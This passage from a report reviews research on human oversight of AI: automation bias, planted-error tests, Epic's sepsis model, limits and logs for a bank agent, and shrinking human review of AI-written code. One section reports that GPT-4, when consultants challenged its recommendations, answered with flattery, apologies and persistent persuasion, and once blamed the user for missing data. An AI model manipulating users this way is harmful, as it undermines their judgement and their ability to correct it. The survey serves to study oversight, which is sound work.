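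The findings about human behaviour may have aged better, especially those from experiments with planted errors. They show how people respond to wrong advice, however rarely a model gives it. But a newer model's mistakes may also be of a different kind, and people who meet fewer of them may check less carefully. Even then, the total number of missed errors could fall. If a model is wrong in 30 of 100 cases and users catch 60 per cent of the errors, they miss 12. If a better model is wrong in 5 cases and users catch only 30 per cent, they miss 3.5. (These figures are invented.)

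### Asking the model to check itself

*How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users*, Walsh's article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of what happens when people question an AI assistant's answers. They analysed conversations in which 72 consultants at the same firm tried to validate GPT-4's answers while choosing which of a fictitious company's clothing brands to invest in. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive tactics in the replies.

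When consultants first questioned a recommendation, GPT-4 typically responded with more statistics and other information to support it. If they persisted, the replies contained apologies, flattery and promises of transparency, but the conclusion stayed the same. After further challenges, the replies used a wider mix of arguments, including claims to credibility and appeals to a shared effort. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the user had failed to provide any financial data.

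Walsh does not say how many consultants gave in, so the study is better evidence of the pressure on them than of its effect. *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants as 244, exactly the number who had access to GPT-4 in the brand case of the 2023 experiment. The two studies therefore probably share their data, and the 72 may be only the consultants who challenged the model, which would mean that about 70 per cent never did.

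Downes, a critic of the study, objects that it tested GPT-4 from 2023 and doubts that the case has a single correct answer. The first objection is fair, because newer models may respond to challenges differently. The second is weaker if the case came from the 2023 experiment, where most consultants without AI agreed on the answer. However, agreement among consultants at one firm does not prove that the answer is correct, and if other answers are reasonable, GPT-4 may have been defending a reasonable judgement rather than a mistake.

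Either way, the assistant's reply is not independent evidence. A model that always defended its answer would be useless as a check on itself, and so would one that always gave way, because the user could not tell a real correction from simple agreement. This problem comes from the chat interface. The bank's complaint sorter also runs on a general-purpose model, but a clerk cannot ask it to justify its answer, so it cannot persuade the clerk to change their mind.

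### Why these studies cannot isolate generality

None of these experiments, on either kind of system, gave the same people both a general-purpose tool and a narrow one, so they don't show whether the same person catches fewer errors with the general-purpose tool. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* considers it plausible that generative models worsen automation bias, because fluent and assured language can convey more confidence than an answer deserves, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

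Comparing separate studies does not answer the question, because they differ in too many other ways. The table compares the British mammography study from the previous section with two of the studies above.

| Study | Who checked | Wrong outputs | Comparison | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British mammography study | 10 experienced screening readers | 28 of 60 | The same readers without the tool | Cancers found among those the tool missed |
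| Beck and colleagues | 2,784 people without specialist training | 4 of the 7 that counted | No group without suggestions | Wrong figures rejected |
| Pakistani trial | 44 physicians with AI training | 3 of 6 in one group | Physicians with unaltered advice | Quality of the diagnosis |

Mammogram readers with the tool found 39 per cent of the cancers it had missed, while Prolific workers in Beck and colleagues' experiment caught 82 per cent of confused digits. This difference is more likely to reflect how hard the errors were to see than how well people check general-purpose output, since anyone can compare two numbers but a tumour may be barely visible. Within Beck and colleagues' experiment, the share of errors caught fell from 82 per cent for easy errors to 31 per cent for hard ones, a wider gap than that between many studies.

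A proper comparison would hold the people, documents and errors constant. Loan officers could check one set of contracts with a narrow tool that fills in eight fixed fields, such as the interest rate and the guarantor, and another set with a chat assistant that writes a summary. The researchers would plant the same errors at the same rate and vary which tool each officer used first. If officers caught fewer errors in the summaries, the cause might be the prose format rather than the type of tool, since a narrow system can also produce prose. A third condition, in which the chat assistant fills in the same eight fields, would help separate the two effects.

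Even that experiment would not show whether, as the theory suggests, people who keep to one task gradually learn where the system goes wrong. Researchers would have to follow people for weeks to test this, with some keeping to one task and others switching among many.

### What the user of a general-purpose system needs

The user needs to know the subject. Beck and colleagues' participants had the emissions rules on the screen and still missed most of the errors that took an understanding of those rules to spot. A loan officer who checks contract summaries needs to know contracts, because training in how language models work could make her more alert but would not enable her to recognise that a clause is missing. But knowledge helps only if people use it to form their own judgement. The physicians in Pakistan knew their subject and had training in AI, and wrong advice was still associated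 with worse diagnoses.

She also needs to check the summary against the contract itself, outside the chat. The consultants had the interviews that contradicted GPT-4, and many still chose the wrong brand. The order of checking probably matters too. Looking up each of the summary's statements in the contract can expose false ones, but to find a missing clause she has to start from the contract and check whether the summary covers each important term. No experiment described so far compared these two methods, but with the first she may read only the parts of the contract that the summary mentions. Code is easier to check because a programmer can run it and see whether it works.

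Finally, the officer has to judge which tasks to give the assistant. The brand case was close to the consultants' ordinary work, yet they could not tell from reading it that GPT-4 would fail on it. How hard a task seems to a person is therefore a poor guide. The officer could instead try the assistant on a few contracts she knows well and see what it leaves out. Five or ten contracts would reveal frequent failures but could easily miss rare ones.

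She should also count the time checking takes. She can judge a draft letter by reading it once, because she knows what she wants to say. But if checking a summary properly means reading all forty pages of the contract, the assistant has saved her very little time.

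## Experiments on training, explanations and other aids to checking

Thorough checking can use up the time that an AI system saves, so organisations look for quicker aids, such as training, explanations and warnings. A good test of these aids counts false alarms as well as detected errors, since an aid may simply make people more suspicious.

### Warnings and practice

Training can teach people how AI systems fail or give them practice in catching the failures. The experiments with language models described above cannot separate the effects of the two, because the Pakistani trial had no untrained group and the consultants' introduction did not cover finding errors. Older experiments come closer to separating them, but they used simple automated aids rather than modern AI.

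In *Automation Bias and Errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and colleagues had people carry out a simulated flight task, alone or in pairs, with an automated aid that sometimes gave a wrong instruction and sometimes failed to report a problem. Training about automation bias made people less likely to follow the wrong instructions, but no better at noticing problems the aid had not reported. Pairs did no better than people working alone. If the same holds for office work, the awareness of automation bias that Article 14 of the AI Act requires might make a loan officer less likely to rely on a wrong score, but it would not help her notice a missing clause that the system had not flagged.

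In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 participants run a simulated industrial process with an aid that diagnosed faults. Some were only told that the aid could be wrong, while others saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The second group checked more of the available information before accepting the aid's advice, though not all of it. The experiment was small, and people who check more do not always find more errors. Still, it gives a bank some reason to spend part of a training day on real mistakes, such as summaries with a clause missing, and less of it on slides about how language models work.

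### A nudge for physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested an aid used at the moment of decision. All 72 physicians had already received AI training. They judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations.

Half the physicians saw the recommendations alone. The others also received a two-part nudge. The first part told them how accurate ChatGPT had been on a benchmark, to give them realistic expectations. For the second part, three language models from different families rated the accuracy of each recommendation, and the physician saw the average as a number and a coloured traffic light. Reviewers who did not know which group an answer came from scored the physicians' reasoning. The group with the nudge scored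 7.6 percentage points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

That result combines all six cases, so it does not establish that physicians rejected wrong advice without also rejecting right advice. If the whole gain came from the three altered cases, scores on those rose by about 15 points. The nudge could also have raised those scores by 20 points and lowered scores on the other three by 5, if physicians had begun to doubt good advice.

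The traffic light prompted physicians to think, but it also gave them a second opinion, and a physician could have done better just by following it. That would still be useful if the light is usually right. But the researchers had inserted the errors on purpose, and other models may spot an inserted error more easily than a mistake they would all have made themselves. A green light on a shared mistake could make physicians less careful than no light at all. Because physicians received both parts of the nudge together, the trial can't show which one helped.

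### Explanations that persuade

Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, tested whether reviewers are better at spotting a bad AI recommendation when they can read the reasons for it. In the experiment, 228 people made 3,002 screening decisions on 48 real entries to a competition run by MIT Solve, which supports projects with a social purpose. Some worked without AI, some saw a recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and some saw a recommendation with a written rationale. According to a seminar notice from UMass Amherst, the model was GPT-4, and 72 of the screeners were experts.

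Screeners with AI were 19 per cent more likely to make the decision the model recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. Adding the rationale to the recommendation did not improve their decisions. But in this 2025 version of the paper, both groups with AI did better than the group without it.

Wright (2026) reports in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that the 2026 version is less favourable to explanations. Recommendations improved decisions only when they came without a rationale. Rationales led people to follow wrong rejections and suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly refuses a flawed recommendation. The researchers attribute this to screeners accepting persuasive text instead of checking for themselves.

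Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes the benchmark as the judgement of four human experts. A "wrongly" rejected proposal is therefore one that those experts would have advanced, and nobody knows whether it would have succeeded.

Other experiments also found little benefit. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, found that narrative explanations made people rely more on predictions, whether right or wrong, and did not meaningfully improve accuracy. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), a language model analysed how each feature of a case might have contributed to another AI's recommendation. People's decisions did not significantly improve, whether they saw the analysis one feature at a time or all at once.

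Explanations can also make people override AI recommendations more often. Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override a recommendation when the explanation highlighted gender than when it highlighted features relevant to the task. Participants suspected bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others. In signal detection terms, the explanations changed people's willingness to object without improving their ability to tell good outputs from bad ones.

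### Explanations that help

An explanation is more useful when checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes a reading comprehension experiment in which an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, and people accepted the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, a researcher interviewed there, argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation that is simpler than the task.

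For the bank, this favours putting a page reference beside each statement in a contract summary over adding a paragraph that defends the summary. The loan officer can open page 23 and see in seconds whether the guarantor's name is right. However, this would not reveal a clause omitted from the summary, nor would any other check that starts from the summary.

Digital Health Insights reports a different benefit from a study of physicians. Explanations written by a language model did not significantly improve diagnostic accuracy beyond what the AI's prediction achieved alone, but physicians' confidence became better aligned with whether they were right. That could matter in a hospital where unsure physicians can ask a colleague, because the cases they are more likely to get wrong would then get a second opinion. It would matter much less to someone with no one to ask.

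### Which cases people should decide

Another approach is to have people check only some of the AI's work. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that estimates each application's chance of advancing and sorts applications into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". Participants in the grading workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* similarly preferred to concentrate on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer that the AI tended to mark too generously, rather than check every test.

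Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out how to draw such lines and then tested the result. (Agarwal and Moehring also worked on the radiology experiment described earlier.) Participants recruited online judged whether factual statements were true. GPT-4o had given each statement a probability of being true, and the researchers made sure these probabilities were calibrated, so that, for example, about 70 per cent of the statements rated at 70 per cent were true.

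In the first stage, each participant judged 30 statements with the AI's probability on the screen. This let the researchers measure how often people were right at each level of AI confidence, which they write as V(x), where x is the probability shown. Following the AI blindly would be right with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The rule is then simple:

let the AI decide if max(x, 1 − x) > V(x); otherwise, give the case to a person

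Suppose that the AI rates 1,000 statements as 95 per cent likely to be true. Accepting them all produces 50 errors. If people who see the same 95 per cent are right only 90 per cent of the time, they produce 100. They might catch 20 of the AI's 50 errors, for example, but wrongly reject 70 true statements. A detection rate of 40 per cent would have doubled the number of errors. For statements that the AI rates at 60 per cent, people need to be right only a little more than 60 per cent of the time to be worth asking. (The accuracy figures are invented.)

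The second stage compared five policies. Each participant judged 40 new statements, eight under each policy.

| AI decides the confident cases | What people see in the cases they decide | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | The AI's probability | Best overall |
| Yes | No AI assessment | Statistically indistinguishable from the best |
| No | The AI's probability | Best if people must decide every case |
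| No | One of three levels, like a traffic light | Statistically indistinguishable from showing the probability |
| No | No AI assessment | Significantly worse than showing the probability |

Every policy's accuracy was within 1.6 percentage points of what the researchers had predicted from the first stage. Most of the benefit came from dividing the cases, because the AI's predictions added little to people's own judgement when its confidence was low. People put less effort into cases where the AI's confidence was high, but this did little damage. The larger problem was that they trusted their own information too much, so they gave the AI's prediction too little weight.

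The bank could use this method for its credit score, since it knows which past borrowers repaid and can check whether the score's probabilities are right. But from December 2027, the AI Act's oversight duties would limit how far the bank could leave people out of decisions, and showing officers the full probability would be the best of the remaining policies. The method is harder to apply to contract summaries because a summary is not simply true or false, and the assistant gives no tested probability that it is complete. Participants in the experiment were also told after every statement whether it was true, which the bank's staff could not expect.

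Better models also change how decisions should be divided between people and AI. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model from 2026, the best policy would still give people a substantial though much smaller share of the statements, but would be only negligibly more accurate than letting the AI decide everything. They calculated this from the earlier participants' behaviour, and it concerns short factual claims, where accepting a false claim is as bad as rejecting a true one.

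### Making reviewers answer for their work

In *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told some participants in a flight simulation that they would have to account for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. These participants showed less automation bias. In an earlier experiment with professional pilots, which Mosier, Skitka and colleagues reported in *Automation Bias* (1998), making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

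A manager can hold a reviewer accountable for the process (what she checked and why she accepted the output) or for the outcome (whether the decision was right). Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared the two in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (1996), using tasks with no automated aid. People who expected to justify their procedure made better judgements on some measures, while accountability for outcomes brought no such benefit. The bonus that Beck and colleagues offered their most accurate participants, which resembles accountability for outcomes, also made no meaningful difference.

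Process accountability is also more practical for contract summaries, because the bank rarely finds out whether a summary was right. A manager could ask the officer to note which sections of the contract she read. She should write this note for every summary, including those she accepts, because Sterz and colleagues warn about requiring reports only for overrides.

### Planting errors to test overseers

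An organisation can find out whether any of these aids works for its own staff by planting errors and counting how many they miss. Airport security already does this with software that inserts images of weapons into X-rays of real bags and records whether the screeners notice.

Planted errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors staff miss. If the bank's staff catch 60 per cent of the planted errors and find 30 real ones, there were probably about 50 real errors, of which staff missed about 20. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to find as the real ones. Suppose the bank plants only confused digits and measures a detection rate of 82 per cent, as in *Bias in the Loop*. It would conclude that its staff had missed about 7 real errors. If the real errors were all conceptual and staff caught only 31 per cent of them, they would have missed about 67.

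Small tests are imprecise as well. A loan officer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors has a measured rate of 60 per cent, but her true rate could plausibly be from 39 to 78 per cent. The bank should therefore use the results to compare procedures across a team, not to rank individuals. It must also remove each planted error before the output reaches a customer, and keep planted errors rare enough that staff do not check more carefully than usual.

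*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) discusses whether empirical tests of human oversight should help to show compliance with the AI Act. The easier alternative is a checklist, with items such as whether a stop button exists and whether the overseer has been told about automation bias. A bank could tick both boxes even if its staff notice hardly any wrong scores. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set time, and assessors would record whether the overseers detect wrong outputs, intervene when necessary and override correctly.

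Such tests are expensive and need people trained in experimental methods. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and nobody has settled how often to repeat the tests after an update or a change of staff. Some requirements also have no right answer to test against, since definitions of fairness conflict. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, for instance by running an empirical test when a checklist gives no clear result. They present no data of their own, but their concern about checklists is reasonable because, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible.

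### Which kind of system each aid was tested on

The table lists only tests of whether an aid changed people's checking or decisions. Its middle column includes older automated aids, which resemble narrow systems because they do one fixed job.

| Aid | Narrow systems and older automated aids | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Flight and process-control simulations | Introduction to prompt writing for consultants |
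| Accuracy cues and traffic lights | None of these experiments | Nudge trial; fact-checking |
| Explanations | Texas McCombs: explanations that highlighted gender | Lane and colleagues: rationales for screening proposals |
| Letting the AI decide confident cases | None of these experiments | Fact-checking |
| Accountability | Flight simulations | Bonus for accuracy in *Bias in the Loop* |

Researchers have tried training, explanations and some form of accountability with both narrow and general-purpose systems, but they have not tested the same version on both with the same people. The studies in the right-hand column also cover only limited uses of general-purpose systems. GPT-4 only screened proposals, GPT-4o only rated statements, and the physicians in the nudge trial worked through six cases that the researchers had chosen. Researchers have not tested any of these aids on people who decide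 for themselves, many times a day, what to ask a chat assistant.

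## Observation of developers and integrators at work

In the experiments so far, people judged outputs that researchers had chosen for them. Integrators and developers make decisions that affect more people. For example, the integrator of a hospital alarm sets the score at which the alarm goes off, and that setting affects every patient. Researchers can study such decisions through hospital records and code archives.

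### A sepsis alarm and one hospital's test of it

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a narrow model that scores patients' risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic had developed and validated the model on 405,000 patient encounters.

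*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan. One measure was the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a random patient without it. A useless model would get 50 per cent. The hospital measured 63 per cent, while Epic's own figure was 76 to 83 per cent, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

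The researchers also counted the outcomes if the alarm went off at a score of 6 or higher. The table is based on their totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| All | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The alarm flagged 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, a sensitivity of 33 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the 6,971 cases it flagged had sepsis, so staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis cases it flagged, only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 flagged cases.

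Epic disputed the study, partly over what counts as sepsis. Epic had relied on billing codes, while the Michigan team used a clinical definition. One of the Michigan researchers accepted that Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms, but considered billing codes too imprecise to matter to patients. A hospital that compared only the two percentages would have missed the difference in definitions.

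The model's use of antibiotic orders to predict sepsis was another weakness. A doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection, so the score could rise after she had acted. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested the same version in two county emergency departments. The model flagged only 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

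A nurse on the ward would have noticed the false alarms, but not the 1,709 cases without an alert. Those were found only when someone compared the scores with the hospital's records. For a narrow system, that comparison is the integrator's job.

### The second version and the work it leaves to hospitals

Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in November 2022. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, it is trained on each hospital's own data and uses a clinical definition of sepsis. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it across 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. The AUC ranged from 82 to 92 per cent, close to the 83 to 86 per cent that Epic had reported, and the new version outperformed the old one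 at every site.

Even a more accurate model has to be set up for each hospital. The researchers calculated the threshold each health system would need to flag 60 per cent of the sepsis cases in the test.

| Health system | Threshold (0 to 100) | Flagged patients who had sepsis | Sepsis cases left out of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 13% | 30.1% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 26% | 15.4% |
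| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 25% | 9.8% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 20% | 20.0% |

With Emory's threshold of 37, Michigan would have missed more cases than it intended, and Emory would have had many more alerts with Michigan's threshold of 14. At another health system, *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* found that a threshold of 25 caught 62 per cent of cases, with six false alerts for each true one. An integrator therefore has to use local records to choose a threshold, and clinicians have to say how many false alerts they can handle.

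The last column matters because Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count, about 30 of every 100 sepsis patients at Michigan. The alarm flagged 60 per cent of the other 70, or about 42, whereas a manager who read "60 per cent sensitivity" might expect it to flag 60 of the 100.

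The number of false alarms also depends on how the integrator counts. The model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers counted each Michigan patient once, about one flagged patient in eight had sepsis. When they counted every score above the threshold, one in 35 was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. A nurse who gets a message for every high score would see a rate closer to one in 35. Silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would reduce the messages but would not make the alarm more accurate.

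Monitoring gets harder once the alarm is in use, because it can affect the records used to judge it. The clinical definition of sepsis depends partly on whether doctors order antibiotics and laboratory cultures. If an alert prompts a doctor to order both, the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the model predicted correctly. Wong and colleagues checked for this in their 2026 study by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new version was introduced, and found no significant change. An integrator could repeat that comparison every few months and ask a doctor to review a sample of files, including some without alerts. Such checks for drift, a gradual change in the system's performance, are part of what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight.

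Some hospitals have not acted on the evidence about the sepsis model. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, but more than 100 organisations were still using the first.

### A test set for the bank's own task

The Michigan team could take its test cases from hospital records, but an integrator who wants a chat assistant to summarise loan contracts has to create the correct answers first. The following example, with invented figures, shows one way to do this.

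The integrator collects 200 old contracts, with a larger share of unusual ones than the bank normally sees, such as contracts with two guarantors. Two lawyers read each contract in full, without seeing a summary, and list the terms that a loan officer needs to know. They settle any disagreements before the test so that a dispute between them is not mistaken for an error by the assistant. The integrator then uses 60 contracts to improve the instructions and keeps the other 140 for the final test.

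Suppose the assistant makes a serious mistake in 14 of the 140 summaries, or 10 per cent. It fails on 10 of the 40 unusual contracts (25 per cent) and 4 of the 100 ordinary ones (4 per cent). If only 5 per cent of the bank's contracts are unusual, the expected error rate in daily work is about 5 per cent:

0.05 × 25% + 0.95 × 4% = 5.05%

The separate rates are more useful than the total, because the bank could let the assistant summarise ordinary contracts and send the unusual ones to a lawyer. Even a perfect result would leave some doubt, because a system that fails on 2 per cent of such contracts would have about a 6 per cent chance of getting through all 140 without a mistake.

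When the supplier replaces the model, the integrator runs the same test again. The new model fails on 12 contracts instead of 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only four of those 12 contracts also failed with the old model, so the new model has corrected ten old mistakes and made eight new ones. Loan officers may have learned to watch for the old mistakes, so they need to hear about the new ones before the switch. If the supplier still offers the old version, the bank can keep using it until they have been told.

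The integrator should also have the language model summarise each contract several times, because it can write a different summary each time. If she keeps adjusting the instructions to fix failures in the 140 contracts, those contracts stop being a fair test, and she has to add some she has not used before.

### Limits and logs for an agent

The integrator of the bank's complaints agent has to test its actions as well as its text, and decide what it can do when it is wrong. The agent might not follow a written instruction to refund no more than £25, so she sets the limit in the payment software, which rejects anything larger and allows one refund per complaint. Larger refunds go to a clerk. The agent can open only the account of the customer who complained.

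Such limits make the cost of errors easier to predict. If the agent handles 1,000 complaints a month and wrongly refunds 2 per cent of them, the bank loses at most £500 a month. Without the limit, the bank could lose more than £500 on a single refund with a misplaced decimal point.

The integrator also keeps a log of each case, with the model version, the instructions, the documents the agent opened, and every action and its result. A tester can then compare the log with the letter to the customer, which may politely promise a refund when the log shows that the payment failed. If a customer complains months later, the log also helps the bank find out whether the cause was the model, an outdated document or a fault in the payment software.

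### More code and less human review

Software developers were among the first to use general-purpose models for a large part of their work, and they leave detailed records. They usually submit a change to a program as a pull request, which a colleague can review before it is merged into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

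The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Some of this growth may have had other causes, so the researchers compared each developer with their own earlier output and with colleagues in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI use multiplied output by about 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, so the exact effect is uncertain. The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, and the researchers regard their estimates as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

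Total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early level, while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The table converts the study's percentages into numbers for every 100 pull requests at the start. These numbers are approximate because they assume the starting percentages apply to early 2025.

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | 19 | 260 |
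| Reviewed by at least one person | 89 | 211 |
| Reviewed with a written comment from a person | 39 | 65 |
| Not reviewed by any other person | 11 | 99 |

People commented on more pull requests than before, but about nine times as many got no human review. Much of the remaining human review consisted of approvals without comment.

However, reviewers still scrutinised AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9 per cent more human comments than other pull requests of similar size by the same developer in the same month. They also took about 20 per cent longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

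He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91 to 85 per cent. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. Developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code.

These are weak measures of undetected errors, though. A developer reverts a change only after someone notices a problem, and a security flaw might go unnoticed for years. Bug fixes per developer rose to 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests, but the researchers could not tell whether the bugs were old or came from new AI-written code.

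### Review in open-source projects

Researchers can use public code archives to check whether other organisations review AI-written code less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations, many of them prominent AI developers. About 80 per cent of pull requests with no signs of AI were reviewed by someone other than the author. The rate for those with signs of AI was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted contributors differently, so a few very active people may account for much of the gap.

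The same analysis found much lower review rates among a group it calls "fleet operators", at below 30 per cent across all the archives and about 40 per cent in those that stayed active throughout. This group's rate was already only about 50 per cent in early 2024, before agents were in use, so AI did not create the habit of skipping review, though it may have made it worse.

*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests that people made with AI were closed without an explicit review. About two-thirds came from people who did not own the code they were changing and might be expected to need more supervision. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it examined were merged faster on average than those from people, but those from four of the five drew more comments. Developers may give agents smaller,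 better-defined tasks, which could explain the speed. It would also explain why the result differs from the one at the company, where the researchers compared changes of similar size.

### How developers supervise an agent while it works

A developer can also catch mistakes before there is a pull request to review. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is Anthropic's study of how people supervise Claude Code, the coding agent it sells, using measures the company chose itself. By default, users have to approve each action. The study found that new users let the agent run without these approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions, while highly experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that this shift takes roughly 750 sessions.

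Experienced users interrupted the agent in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with 5 per cent for new users, where a turn is one request and the work that follows it. This suggests that experienced users move from approving every step to monitoring the work and intervening when something looks wrong. It doesn't show that they catch more errors, because users could also interrupt when they change their minds.

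Monitoring is demanding because agents do a lot of work between requests. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions, in which each request led to about ten actions on average. If that average also holds for experienced users in the earlier data, they interrupted about once every 110 actions.

In the later study, users made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do, but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. The study counted a session as a verified success only if there was evidence such as passing tests. People whom the analysis rated as novices at the task reached verified success in 15 per cent of sessions, compared with 28 to 33 per cent for people with at least intermediate expertise. Success rates differed less by occupation. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs reached verified success 34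 per cent of the time and everyone else 29 per cent.

Anthropic concludes that subject knowledge matters more than programming skill. An accountant who knows which rules a program must follow can notice when it breaks one, even if she can't read the code. This agrees with *Bias in the Loop*, where people missed most of the errors that took an understanding of emissions rules to spot.

But Claude itself rated the users' expertise from the transcripts, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so people may have looked like novices because their sessions went badly. The success measure also can't detect errors that neither the user nor the tests noticed. If the accountant's program gives the right totals but exposes customer data, the session could still count as a verified success. A bank would need a programmer to look for that kind of mistake.

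### Amazon's outages and senior sign-off

Some companies may respond to such risks by asking senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes. In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon had done this after a series of outages on its retail website. Ars Technica's *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026) carried the newspaper's account of an internal briefing note, which listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and said that safeguards for new uses of generative AI were not yet fully established. According to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*, the requirement applied to junior and mid-level engineers.

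Amazon denied much of this. It said that only one of the recent incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. It also told Fortune (2026) that junior and mid-level engineers did not need senior approval for AI-assisted changes.

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) includes both these denials and further reports about internal documents. According to the Financial Times, someone deleted a reference to AI-assisted changes from a document before the meeting about the outages. CNBC reported that a senior vice president planned to add "controlled friction" to changes affecting the most important parts of the site. That could mean more checks without requiring senior approval, so the reports do not establish whether Amazon ever required it.

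Amazon accepts that in one incident an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. It blames the scale of the damage on its own systems, which let one person's error spread further than it should have. The AI had written no code, so reviewing AI-written code would not have prevented the incident. The engineer could have checked the advice against a current source. An integrator could have removed the outdated page from the documents available to the tool, or limited how much of the site a single change could affect.

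Senior approval would also take a lot of time. Suppose a team has 30 junior and mid-level engineers and ten senior ones, and works at the pace of the company that He and colleagues studied. If each of the 30 submits 44 pull requests a month and 90 per cent are AI-written, the senior engineers have to approve about 1,190 a month, or roughly six each per working day, on top of their own work. Some would probably start approving changes without reading them properly.

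He et al. recommend deciding in advance which changes can go ahead without human review, and tracking which code people no longer review. A bank might accept a correction to a help page if it passes automated tests, but require a senior engineer to read any change to its payment software.

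## Surveys and experiments on senior managers and boards

At a bank, a senior manager usually decides which software changes can go ahead without human review. Senior managers seldom check code, loan scores or contract summaries themselves. They choose what the bank uses AI for, how much time staff get for checking, and who is accountable for the results.

The time they allow can matter as much as the skill of the person checking. Suppose staff have the chat assistant summarise 600 contracts a month, and comparing a summary with its contract takes 30 minutes. Proper checking then takes 300 hours a month, roughly the work of two full-time employees. A manager who allows five minutes per summary has paid for 50 hours. She has put a ceiling on the detection rate without reading a single summary. (These figures are invented.)

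### Approving uses that staff invent

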